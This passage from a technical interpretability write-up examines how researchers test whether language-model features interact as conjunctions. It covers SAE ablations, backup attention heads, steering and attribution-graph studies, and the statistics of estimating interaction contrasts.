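The random directions show that not every push of this size causes the damage. They don't test whether the three features have a special joint effect, because models are often less sensitive to random directions than to features. Pushing one feature a similar distance is a better comparison, and it removes much of the apparent interaction. In Llama, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen themselves attribute the difference between joint and single suppression to magnitude. In Gemma, the single push also did a great deal of damage, though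 it was somewhat longer than the joint one (400 instead of 345).

Adding the features in Qwen shows the control's effect even more clearly. With a coefficient of 500, the joint edit put philosophical words into 88.9 percent of the practical answers, while the philosophy feature alone put them into none. Doubling that feature's coefficient raised the share to 55.6 percent.

Another control provides the strongest evidence that intervening on the three Qwen features causes a specific kind of damage, though not more damage overall. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected five other sets of three latents that were active on practical tasks, with the same total push. None of the 360 outputs from these sets contained the invented codes, compared with 7 of 72 for the original set. All five sets did more damage by a standard measure of broken text, at 8.3 to 54.2 percent compared with 4.2 percent for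 the original. The detector for invented codes probably favors the original set, because one pattern it checks for, "Vc." followed by a number, came from the jointly suppressed recipes.

Even if the joint effect is real, it suggests an OR rather than an AND. If a recipe required all three features, suppressing any one of them would do harm. Here, suppressing one feature is harmless but suppressing them together is not, which means that the features can substitute for each other. This is the same sign reversal under removal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also describe the features as individually substitutable and jointly necessary.

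Suppressing two features usually left recipes and tire instructions readable, but suppressing any pair made the engine explanation fail. One remaining feature was therefore usually enough for the first two tasks, while the engine explanation needed at least two. A threshold on a sum would produce both patterns if the threshold were higher for some tasks than for others.

It is also unclear whether these edits removed anything from the practical answers. The philosophy latent's average activation was only about 12 higher on typical introspective answers than on practical ones. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, subtracting 500 goes far past zero. The model may not use thoughts about consciousness to write a soup recipe. Each edit alone might keep the activations inside a stable region while the combined edits move them out of it, which would give the same results without any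 substitution.

### Compensation by backup components

A model can also compensate for an ablation while it runs. Gong and colleagues studied this with the three main IOI heads in GPT-2 small and their eight backups. Before any ablation, the logit difference was 2.57. Ablating the heads lowered it as follows:

| Ablated heads | Sum of the separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
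| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If the two groups of heads are the constituents, the interaction contrast is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72, which is negative, as it would be for an OR.

In the unedited model, the backups contributed 0.57 directly to the logit difference, and the main heads contributed 2.52. Ablating the main heads changed the backups' outputs, raising their contribution to 1.68. When the main heads were ablated but the backups were frozen at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

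This compensation was gradual. As Gong and colleagues reduced the main heads' output by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the size of the backups' output grew by 4, 8, 11 and 15 percent. A stable region would more likely produce little change followed by a jump, so varying the size of the reduction can help distinguish the two explanations.

Normalization explains part of the interaction between the heads. Transformers rescale activations before most steps, so removing one component changes how strongly the others count. When the researchers kept the scaling factors at their original values, the backup heads retained 81 percent of the growth in their effect.

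Ablating components one at a time cannot reliably find backups. Gong and colleagues prove this with a model whose output depends on q + (1 − q)a, which is an OR of q and a. Here q is 1 if the main component is present, and a is 1 if the backup is present. While q is 1, changing a has no effect, so the backup looks like an irrelevant component.

Conditional co-ablation measures each candidate head's effect before and after removing the main heads, then ranks the candidates by how much the size of that effect grows. If the experimenter removes only one other head, the signed change in the effect is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed. If the experimenter removes several, the change is the sum of all the interactions that link the candidate to them.

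The method ranked the known backups above other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The strongest standard attribution method applied to the unedited model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the main heads in the unedited model scored 0.93, but ablating the heads it selected matched the effect of ablating the known backups less closely. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave an average score of about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage.

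Compensation can also hide a real AND. Suppose "warning" normally requires red and triangle, but a backup head can restore the answer from the word "hazard" when red is missing. Ablating "red" then has little effect, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. To check, the experimenter can look for components whose contribution to "warning" grows after the ablation, freeze them at their original outputs, and ablate "red" again. Freezing every later component would hide the damage, because some of them normally carry the effect of red to the output.

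## What experiments on language models have measured

Most published experiments test whether the effects of separate latents, heads or concepts add, and only a few examine a single unit that seems to combine two constituents. Ma and colleagues made the broadest measurement of additivity by ablating random combinations of SAE latents in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B.

### Sixteen latents at a time

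For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 latents with the highest activations at one layer and token. They drew 384 random subsets of these latents, including each latent with probability 1/2. For each subset, they subtracted the contributions of the latents left out, kept the rest of the activation (including the SAE's reconstruction error), and ran the remaining layers. They usually measured a logit difference as the output. The six tasks included subject-verb agreement, factual recall and indirect object identification (IOI).

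They fitted an additive model, with a constant and one effect per latent, to 256 of the subsets and tested it on the other 128. The SAE additivity residual, SAR₁, is the share of the variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

SAR₁ = mean squared error of the best additive model / variance of the response across subsets

SAR₂ is the same quantity after adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents.

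The median SAR₁ was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task. In a control where the response was a weighted sum of the activation, it was zero apart from rounding, so the procedure doesn't create interactions by itself. But almost any curvature in the later layers makes SAR₁ positive, so its size is more informative than its sign. At one fixed layer per model, the medians ranged from 0.015 (IOI in Mistral) to 0.082 (pronoun choice in Llama), so an additive model explained about 92 to 98 percent of the variance.

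The residual was usually larger in earlier layers, where more of the model still has to run. For a name-copying task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.013 at layer 10. The residual also depended on the size of the edit. Subtracting only half of each contribution lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

Pair terms captured much of what the additive model missed. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured responses on unseen subsets, rose from an average of 0.9782 to 0.9959 and improved in all 18 combinations of model and task. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse predictions in every combination, so the improvement did not come just from having more parameters.

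Ma and colleagues also found that later layers respond more additively to SAE latents than to arbitrary mixtures of them. They replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The real latents had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 comparisons, although the gap varied. In Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures on subject-verb agreement, but 0.065 and 0.066 on comparing numbers.

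This is not evidence against conjunctions, because an SAE may have already put a conjunction into a single latent, where it no longer appears as an interaction between latents. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) demonstrates this with a small transformer compiled from a program, so the location of every variable is known. The program reads sequences of the letters A, B and C and detects an A followed by a B. If the variables include the finished "AB" detector, an additive model predicts the result perfectly. If the variables are only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", the additive model explains about half of the variance, and adding their product raises this to 100 percent. The earlier formula, (1 − p)/(1 + p), also gives one half for a perfect AND whose constituents are each present a third of the time.

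Erramilli then ablated the detector in the final layer and wrote back a version reconstructed from the two separate variables. An additive reconstruction restored the output only to an R² of about 0.55, while one that included their product restored it completely. This clearly shows that the output uses a conjunction, but the model was built to contain one.

### What a small residual can hide

A perfect AND of two latents has a SAR₁ of one third when each is present half the time. The fixed-layer medians are far below this, but they describe 16 latents rather than two. As calculated earlier, a perfect AND of two latents alongside fourteen additive latents of the same size gives a SAR₁ of about 0.017, slightly more than the whole residual for IOI in Mistral.

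The part of the residual that pair terms explain is a sum of squared interaction contrasts:

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = Σ (average I of the pair)² / (16 × variance of the response)

For factual recall in Mistral, SAR₁ was 0.055, and pairs accounted for about 83 percent of it, or 0.046. If a single pair produced all of the pairwise share, its interaction contrast would be 4√0.046 ≈ 0.86 standard deviations of the response. If all 120 pairs contributed equally, each contrast would be only about 0.08 standard deviations. Both cases give the same SAR₁, so we can't tell from the residual whether the model has one strong conjunction or many weak interactions.

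The formula also discards the sign of each interaction. It averages each pair's interaction over the settings of the other latents before squaring, so a pair that is superadditive in some settings and subadditive in others can contribute nothing to the pairwise part.

Selecting only the 16 strongest latents creates a further problem for composites. On a red triangle, the "red triangle" latent might be selected while absorption keeps the separate "red" and "triangle" latents off, so the experiment would treat the composite as one indivisible unit. For four example prompts, Ma and colleagues plot the response after ablating single latents and pairs, which, together with the unedited run, covers all four on/off combinations of each pair. But these are pairs of latents that were active on the same prompt, with no sign that a third latent combines them.

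### Larger residuals under steering

Ma and colleagues found a much larger residual when they added latents to Llama-3.1 8B. They used 16 published steering latents, each from a different layer between 12 and 30, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The response was the share of correct answers. SAR₁ was 0.642, and adding pair terms lowered the residual to 0.389 and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

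A residual of 0.642 is almost twice that of a perfect two-part AND, but it is weak evidence for conjunctions. Accuracy depends on a threshold, which can create interactions even if the effects on the logits add. Steering an early layer can also change how the model responds to steering in a later one. The results also varied widely by subject. Pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.506 to 0.416 in law. Adding pair terms increased prediction error on unseen combinations in five of the fourteen subjects.

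Erramilli steered Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions, one per layer, and found almost no interaction between them. The experiment used a smoother outcome, the log-probability of beginning a refusal relative to beginning a compliant answer. An additive model explained 98.3 percent of the variance on unseen edits and prompts, and adding all 28 pair terms barely changed that figure. However, all eight directions represent the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so the experiment did not test whether two different concepts form a conjunction.

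### Combining a country with a relation

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, address the question more directly by combining two concepts that together determine an answer. They asked Gemma-2-2B about the capital, currency and language of ten countries. On each prompt, they linked latents in neighboring layers whose activations rose and fell together across tokens, then discarded latents active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text. Some of the remaining linked groups, which they call components, corresponded to countries and others to relations such as "capital".

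To change an answer, they set the latents in one component to zero and amplified those in another. They counted a success when the model gave the answer that matched the amplified component:

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For example, the answer to one prompt was China's currency. Replacing both "China" with "Nigeria" and "currency" with "capital" led the model to give "Abuja" a probability of 70 percent and "Lagos" 25 percent.

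Addition can produce this compound answer, even though it looks like a conjunction. If the Nigeria component adds 5 to the logit of every Nigerian answer, and the capital component adds 5 to the logit of every capital, then "Abuja" gains 10, while "Naira" and "Beijing" gain 5 each. "Abuja" therefore gets the highest logit even though no part of the model represents "the capital of Nigeria".

The ablations fit this picture of separate votes. On a prompt about China's capital, ablating the China component made other capitals the most likely answers, led by Madrid at 39 percent. Ablating the capital component instead left "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai" among the top five. Each component kept promoting its own kind of answer without the other. The probabilities of "Beijing" fill three of the four cells:

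| Components ablated | Probability of "Beijing" |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| China | Below 5% |
| Capital | 6.4% |
| Both | Not reported |

Measuring the missing cell, with both components ablated, could distinguish addition from an AND. The first three values are about 3.5, below −2.9 and −2.7 in log-odds. If the effects add, the double ablation should lower the log-odds to about −9.1 or less, a probability of roughly 0.01 percent. If "Beijing" depends on an AND, the second ablation should have little further effect, and the probability should stay at a few percent.

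The success rates are also compatible with both explanations. For country facts, the joint rate of 90 percent is close to the 89 percent expected if the two replacements succeed or fail independently (0.96 × 0.93), which suggests that they rarely interfere with each other. One failure shows that the separation was incomplete. When Deng and colleagues tried to steer from the antonym of "break" to the capitalized form of "include", the model answered "Exclude", which is a capitalized antonym of "include". The old relation had remained after its ablation and combined with the new concept and relation.

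Deng and colleagues also selected components partly by hand. For country facts, they chose those whose ablation changed the answers in the most compositional way, so the clean division into countries and relations is partly a result of that choice. Their edits left out the SAE's reconstruction error.

### Candidate conjunctions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for intermediate steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns sparse features to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then tested the graph by editing groups of features in the original model.

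One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to a group of features labeled "say Austin". Inhibiting either the Dallas features or the capital features weakened "say Austin". Inhibiting the Dallas features also weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", while inhibiting the capital features did the reverse. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

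The experiments support the intermediate step through Texas, but they don't show that "say Austin" is an AND. They include the unedited run and runs with either the Texas side or the capital side removed, but none with both removed. The model could also select "Austin" by adding separate boosts for Texan places and for capitals, as with "Beijing".

Strong inhibition can also make a sum look like an AND. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppose "say Austin" simply adds an input of 1 from "Texas" and 1 from "capital", and can't go below zero. Setting "Texas" to zero would halve the activation of "say Austin" from 2 to 1, as expected for addition. Setting "Texas" to −1 would cancel the input from "capital" and turn "say Austin" off, as expected for an AND.

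Arithmetic is a stronger candidate. The sums 6 + 9 and 8 + 7 both end in 5, while 6 + 7 ends in 3 and 8 + 9 ends in 7. To get all four right, a model has to combine the digits nonlinearly, for the same reason as with first and last names. Answering "Austin" doesn't require this, because it is the right answer for only one combination of state and relation.

Lindsey and colleagues describe "lookup table features" in Haiku, including one that is active when one of the numbers being added ends in 6 and the other in 9. They plotted the activity of such features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each grid shows the feature's activation in all four cases (both conditions hold, only the first, only the second, or neither) without any edits to the model. A threshold on the sum of "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" would produce the same grid. In an SAE, that threshold could be an artifact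 of the encoder. A transcoder approximates the model's MLP layers, so its threshold may reflect a real nonlinear step in the model.

The same feature is also active outside explicit arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Suppressing the feature changed the prediction, and replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed 1995 to 1998. The replacement changed the composite but not the text that supplies its constituents, so it is good evidence that later layers use the feature. However, the researchers did not first remove any part of the feature's direction that overlaps with the separate digits.

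Another experiment compared a composite with one of its constituents. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model how to make a bomb, with the word "bomb" hidden in the initials of a phrase. The model spelled out the word and started to comply before it refused. Activating a feature for "making a bomb" at the spelled-out word, at ten times the strength it later reached on its own, could make the model refuse immediately. Activating more general "bomb" features did not have this effect at any strength they tried. Refusal never became the most likely response, and its probability rose to 6 percent at most. They did not activate the request to make something on its own, or both constituents without the composite.

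Behavior alone can also look like an AND. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either product alone. It would presumably also write one for a cleaning method that uses neither, which would complete the truth table. The refusal may depend on the specific combination, or on a total level of danger that passes a threshold only when both products are present. Pairing bleach with a product that is as hazardous as ammonia on its own, but safe to mix with bleach, would help distinguish these explanations.

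These examples show what can happen in Haiku but don't establish how often it happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes.

### Four complete cells for groups of heads

Erramilli measured all four cells in GPT-2 small, but for groups of attention heads. The experiment used the IOI task and ablated the three main heads, known as name movers, along with either their eight backups or two negative name movers, which work against names that earlier heads are copying. The reported drops in the logit difference are enough to reconstruct the cells. The values below are relative to the run with both groups ablated:

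| First and second group | Neither intact | First only | Second only | Both intact | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | 0 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.87 | −1.06 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 0 | 2.13 | −0.44 | −0.14 | −1.83 |

The first row comes from one prompt template, and the second is an average over eight variants. Erramilli measures the damage from ablations and so reports both interactions as positive.

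Name movers and backups again behave roughly like an OR, because either group alone produces at least 75 percent of the joint effect. Name movers and negative name movers instead behave like "A and not B", because the response is high only when the name movers are intact and the negative name movers are not. The negative name movers lower the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers are writing the answer, but by only 0.44 when they are not. The interaction has the same sign for both pairs, so distinguishing the two rules requires looking at the individual cells.

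A second experiment ablated random subsets of these heads and predicted the results from the number of heads missing in each group. An additive model explained 75.2 percent of the variance. Adding the interaction between name movers and backups raised this only to 77.4 percent, while adding the interaction with negative name movers raised it to 88.7 percent. The backup interaction is large when whole groups are missing, but most subsets remove only some of the heads. As with SAR₁, an interaction contrast can be large even when including the interaction improves average prediction only slightly.

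### Latents for a name in a role

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE on layer 9 activations at the final token, using the same model and task. For each of 16 names, at least one latent was strongly active when the name was the indirect object (the correct answer) and weakly active or off when it was the subject. A latent for "Mary is the indirect object" therefore looks like a composite of a name and a role.

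The activations cover three of the four cells in the AND's truth table. The latents had average activations of about 30 to 52 when the name had the right role and 0 to 7 when it had the other role. They also perfectly separated prompts where the name was the answer from prompts that did not contain the name. The cell with neither constituent is harder to fill because every IOI prompt has some name as its indirect object.

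Munigety ablated the latents themselves but not the name and role separately. Removing one latent lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of 3.77, on prompts where its name was the answer. It had almost no effect on other prompts. Cumulative ablation of the most selective latents gave these results:

| Latents ablated | Average logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
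| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the model has redundant pathways. The small effect of the first ablation supports this, but the cumulative results add little evidence. The ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, so ablating all ten mostly removes one relevant latent from each of ten kinds of prompt. If the 16 names are equally common and each latent matters only for its own name, the average drop should be 10/16 × 0.67 ≈ 0.42, close to the measured 0.39. Testing for redundancy would require ablating several latents that support the same name on the same prompt.

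When Munigety rephrased the prompts, the latents remained strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A four-cell test on a single template could therefore misestimate how much the model relies on a composite latent.

### The cells that are still missing

None of these studies edits both constituents of a composite latent, separately and together, while recording the latent's activation and the model's output in all four cells. The main candidates have different gaps:

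| Candidate | What the experiments measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Beijing" from China and capital | Output with both components intact and with each one ablated | Output with both ablated |
| "Say Austin" from Texas and capital | Activation and output with both sides intact and with each one inhibited | Both inhibited, and edits that stop at the level for "absent" |
| Lookup feature for 6 + 9 | Activation on natural sums in all four cells, and output after suppressing or replacing the feature | Output with both digits removed |
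| "Making a bomb" | Output after inserting the composite or "bomb" | Output after inserting the request alone, or both constituents without the composite |
| A name as indirect object | Activation in three cells, and output after ablating the latent | Separate and joint edits of name and role |

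## Estimating the interaction and reaching a verdict

The published experiments leave some cells empty, so this example uses invented numbers. An experimenter writes 200 sentences about a blue circular road sign. Each sentence gives four matched runs: one unchanged, and one each with "red", "triangle" and both patched in at an early layer. In each run, the experimenter records the composite latent's activation at a later layer and the logit difference between "warning" and "prohibited" at the end of the sentence.

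### A worked example with invented numbers

The experimenter calculates the interaction contrast separately for each set. If the logit differences in one set are −2.6 with neither constituent, −2.5 with red, −2.2 with triangle and −0.5 with both, then

I = −0.5 + 2.5 + 2.2 − 2.6 = 1.6

Averaging over all 200 sets gives these invented results:

| Response | Neither | Red only | Triangle only | Both | Mean I | Standard deviation of I | 95% interval for mean I |
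|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent activation | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.63 to 3.97 |
| Logit difference | −2.00 | −1.10 | −0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.76 | −0.20 to 0.30 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap over prompts. The experimenter draws 200 sets at random with replacement from the original 200, keeping each set's four cells together, and averages their values of I. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval.

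The latent looks like an AND, since each constituent alone produces at most 5 percent of the joint effect. The individual sets will show that the output is not additive, even though it looks additive here. Red raises the logit difference by 0.90, triangle by 1.05, and both together by 2.00.

### The cost in precision

Suppose each cell has n independent runs with standard deviation s. The mean of each cell then has a variance of s²/n. The effect of red alone is the difference between two cell means, while I combines four. Variances add whether the means are added or subtracted, so

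standard error of a single effect = √(2s²/n) = √2·s/√n

standard error of I = √(4s²/n) = 2s/√n

Estimating I as precisely as a single effect therefore takes twice as many runs per cell. The variance of I is the sum, over the four cells, of each cell's variance divided by its number of runs. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that when the cells differ in size, the smallest one dominates this sum. With 200 runs in three cells and 10 in the fourth, the standard error is 0.34s, compared with 0.14s for 200 runs in every cell. Cell sizes can easily be this unequal in natural text, where some combinations are rare.

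The number of runs needed also depends on the size of I. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) compares I with a main effect, which is the effect of one factor averaged over both levels of the other. I has twice the standard error of a main effect, so if it is also half the size, detecting it takes 16 times as much data. For a pure AND, the main effects are 0.5 and I is 1, so both take the same amount of data to detect. For the partial sum with cells 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the main effects are still 0.5 but I is only 0.2, so detecting I takes 25 times as much data as detecting a main effect. An experiment that can easily detect an AND may therefore be far too small to distinguish a partial sum from addition.

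Matched prompts reduce the standard error because the runs in a set share most of their wording. If one sentence makes "warning" unusually likely in all four cells, this cancels out of I. When every pair of cells has the same correlation r across sets, the standard error becomes

2s√(1 − r)/√n

In the example, suppose the logit difference in each cell has a standard deviation of 2. Four unrelated groups of 200 prompts would give a standard error of 0.28. The matched sets give 1.76/√200 = 0.12. Unmatched prompts would need about five times as many runs to reach that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends matching for the same reason when researchers compare two models on the same questions.

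Rerunning a prompt adds no information when the outcome is a logit, because the result is always the same. If the experimenter can only sample answers, repeated samples reduce the noise within each prompt but not the variation between prompts.

The 200 sets also have to be independent. If they consist of 20 paraphrases of each of ten scenes, they may contain little more information than ten sets. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The remedy is to resample whole scenes, just as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

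Erramilli used a more elaborate bootstrap for the attention heads in GPT-2 small. The prompts combined four sentence frames with 128 pairs of names, and the bootstrap resampled both. This gave a 95 percent interval of 1.57 to 2.08 for the size of the interaction between name movers and negative name movers. With only four frames, however, the interval is weak evidence about very different sentences.

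### Testing for a negligible interaction

The interval for the output includes zero, so I is not statistically significant, but this alone does not establish additivity. With only 20 sets and the same mean and standard deviation, the 95 percent interval would run from −0.77 to 0.87. That range includes no interaction, but also one that makes up more than 40 percent of the joint effect. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reporting such results as "no effect" one of the most widespread errors in science.

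An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every interaction large enough to matter. The experimenter chooses a margin before looking at the results, then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether I could be as low as the negative margin and one for whether it could be as high as the positive margin. If the tests reject both possibilities, the experimenter concludes that I lies between the two margins.

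There is no universal margin, but the hypotheses suggest a scale. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that weakens muscle. If acidity could explain the weakness only by changing the pH by about 0.3, a margin of 0.1 is strict enough to rule out that explanation. Likewise, an AND predicts that I equals the whole joint effect. If pilot prompts show a joint effect of about 2, the experimenter could set the margin at 0.4, or 20 percent. The example then gives

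t = (0.05 + 0.4)/0.124 = 3.6

t = (0.05 − 0.4)/0.124 = −2.8

Both tests reject at the 5 percent level. Equivalently, the 90 percent interval, −0.16 to 0.26, lies within the margin. With 20 sets, the interval would run from −0.63 to 0.73, and the test would fail.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for the number of sets needed. To have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true mean of I is zero, the experimenter needs about

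n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (1.76/0.4)² ≈ 166

Halving the margin to 0.2 would raise this to about 660.

Combining this equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four outcomes. The interaction, I, can be different from zero and outside the margin, different from zero but too small to matter, indistinguishable from zero and within the margin, or undetermined. Only the second and third outcomes, in which the equivalence test passes, support additivity, and only for the average prompt.

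Claiming an AND requires a clearly positive interaction I and an equivalence test for each single-constituent cell, to show that each constituent alone has a negligible effect. All three tests must pass, so running three does not raise the chance of wrongly claiming an AND.

### Opposite signs that average to zero

The output in the example passes the equivalence test, but its values of I have a standard deviation of 1.76, far larger than their mean of 0.05. The experimenter had written half of the sentences with an extra clause saying that drivers should slow down. Separating the two kinds of sentence gives these invented averages:

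| Sentences | Neither | Red only | Triangle only | Both | Mean I | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 plain | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.3 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 1.58 to 1.82 |
| 100 with "slow down" | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.6 | −1.72 to −1.48 |

The output is close to an AND in the plain sentences. In the other sentences, either constituent alone is almost enough, as in an OR. An additive model fits the average over all the sentences but doesn't fit either kind separately.

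A plot of the 200 values of I would clearly show the two groups. But the experimenter should not sort the sets into groups by the sign of I, because this always produces one positive and one negative group. If the true interaction were zero everywhere and the values varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.6, the sorted groups would average about 0.48 and −0.48. The experimenter should instead define the groups by something known before the measurement, such as the presence of "slow down". If they notice the pattern only afterwards, they have to confirm it on new sentences.

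### Selecting pairs on one set of prompts and testing on another

A researcher may search many pairs of latents for the largest interaction instead of starting with one latent. Sixteen latents form 120 pairs. If no pair interacts, testing each at the 5 percent level still produces about six false positives on average. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.12, the largest of the 120 estimates would typically be about 0.34 in magnitude by chance alone.

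Corrections for multiple testing make the threshold stricter. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the selected pairs, so it suits a search whose results will be checked by later experiments. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies these corrections to every comparison it runs, because correcting only for the comparisons in the final report leaves out the unsuccessful ones. The count should also include each additional layer, output token or dose that the researcher tries.

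A correction for multiple comparisons does not remove the exaggeration in the selected estimates. The blog post on sample sizes illustrates this with a true interaction of 0.7 standard errors. The interaction would be significant in only 10 percent of experiments, and the estimates in those experiments would average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. The researcher should therefore select a pair on one group of prompts and estimate its I on another. If the researcher tests only one pair on the second group, that test needs no correction.

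Selecting prompts by their activations can cause the same bias. If the experimenter picks the red-triangle sentences that activate the latent most strongly, the mean activation in the cell with both constituents is high partly by chance. The sentences in the other three cells were not selected this way, so the interaction estimate I is too large. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing sentences for their content, or by discarding the activations used for selection and measuring all four cells on new sentences.

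The result can also depend on how the data are split. Erramilli tested whether including interactions between groups of heads improved predictions for held-out ablations, using 200 different splits. The interaction between name movers and negative name movers improved predictions in all 200. The interaction between backup heads and negative name movers improved them in 154, although its effect in the main analysis was indistinguishable from zero, so testing on only one split could have made it look real.

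### Gradients miss an AND from the baseline

Running four cells for thousands of pairs is expensive, so researchers often start with a gradient approximation. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with a′ as

(a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Here M is the outcome, such as a logit difference, and ∇M is its gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once.

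The gradient estimate fails for an AND when neither constituent is present. Suppose a latent computes ReLU(A + B − 1), where A is red and B is triangle. At A = B = 0, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the slope is zero. The gradient therefore predicts that adding red, triangle or both has no effect. This is correct for either feature alone, but adding both raises the latent to 1.

Starting from the run with both constituents works better. The ReLU is active there with a slope of 1, so the gradient correctly predicts that removing either constituent lowers the latent by 1. But it also predicts that removing both lowers the latent by 2, when the latent can fall only from 1 to 0. A linear approximation around any single run adds the separate effects, so it always implies that I is zero.

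Gradients from two runs can give a better estimate, because I is the effect of red with a triangle minus its effect without one. The gradient in the run with both constituents gives 1 for the first effect, and the gradient in the run with neither gives 0 for the second. The difference is 1, which is correct. Screening pairs this way takes little compute, but it can be inaccurate. If the bias were −1.5 instead of −1, the latent would reach only 0.5 with both constituents, but the estimate would still be 1.

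*Attribution Patching* warns that the method neglects interactions and recommends it for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. A search from the baseline may find that the composite latent matters but miss both of its constituents, as with the "Nobel Peace" neuron.

### Second-order estimates and sampled subsets

A second-order estimate uses the earlier formula for INT, but takes the matrix of second derivatives, H, at the starting activation instead of averaging it between the runs. If δ_A and δ_B are the changes that add red and triangle, then

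I ≈ δ_Aᵀ H δ_B

A second backward pass gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ_A without computing the whole Hessian. The dot product of Hδ_A with any other direction at the same location then estimates the interaction between red and that direction.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used such products to correct the estimated effects of single components. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the correction lowered the error for the five most important components from 18.1 to 12.0 percent. Dividing each change into five smaller steps lowered it to 3.0 percent. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 percent, while five steps lowered it to 18.0 percent. These corrections use only each component's own curvature, δ_Aᵀ H δ_A, and leave out the cross term that estimates I, so applying them to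 "red" and "triangle" separately will still miss the interaction.

A ReLU causes a further problem. It consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, and the second-order estimate for the inactive latent is therefore also zero. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) replaces the ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus and averages the second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the full input.

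The averaging is essential. With a fairly sharp SoftPlus (β = 10), the second derivative at the baseline gives an interaction of only 0.0005. Averaging it over all combinations of doses from 0 to 1 gives 0.86, the exact I of the smoothed latent. Janizek and colleagues use a different weighting, so their interaction score differs from I. For a response equal to the product AB, their two cross terms add up to 0.5, although I is 1.

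Fitting pair terms to random subsets, as Ma and colleagues did with SAE latents, requires no derivatives. If only a few terms are large, this can take far fewer runs than measuring every pair. Erramilli tested the idea on an artificial system with 64 components, which form 2,016 pairs, where only two single effects and two pairs mattered. Between 64 and 72 combined measurements were enough to find the pairs and predict new combinations, while methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variance even with 256 measurements.

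A language model may have many weak interactions instead of two strong ones, in which case more measurements would be needed. With noisy measurements, Erramilli could still identify the right pairs even when the estimates of their strength were too inaccurate for prediction. Gradients and sampled subsets are therefore best for making a shortlist, and the final estimate should come from the four cells on new prompts.

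### The decision table

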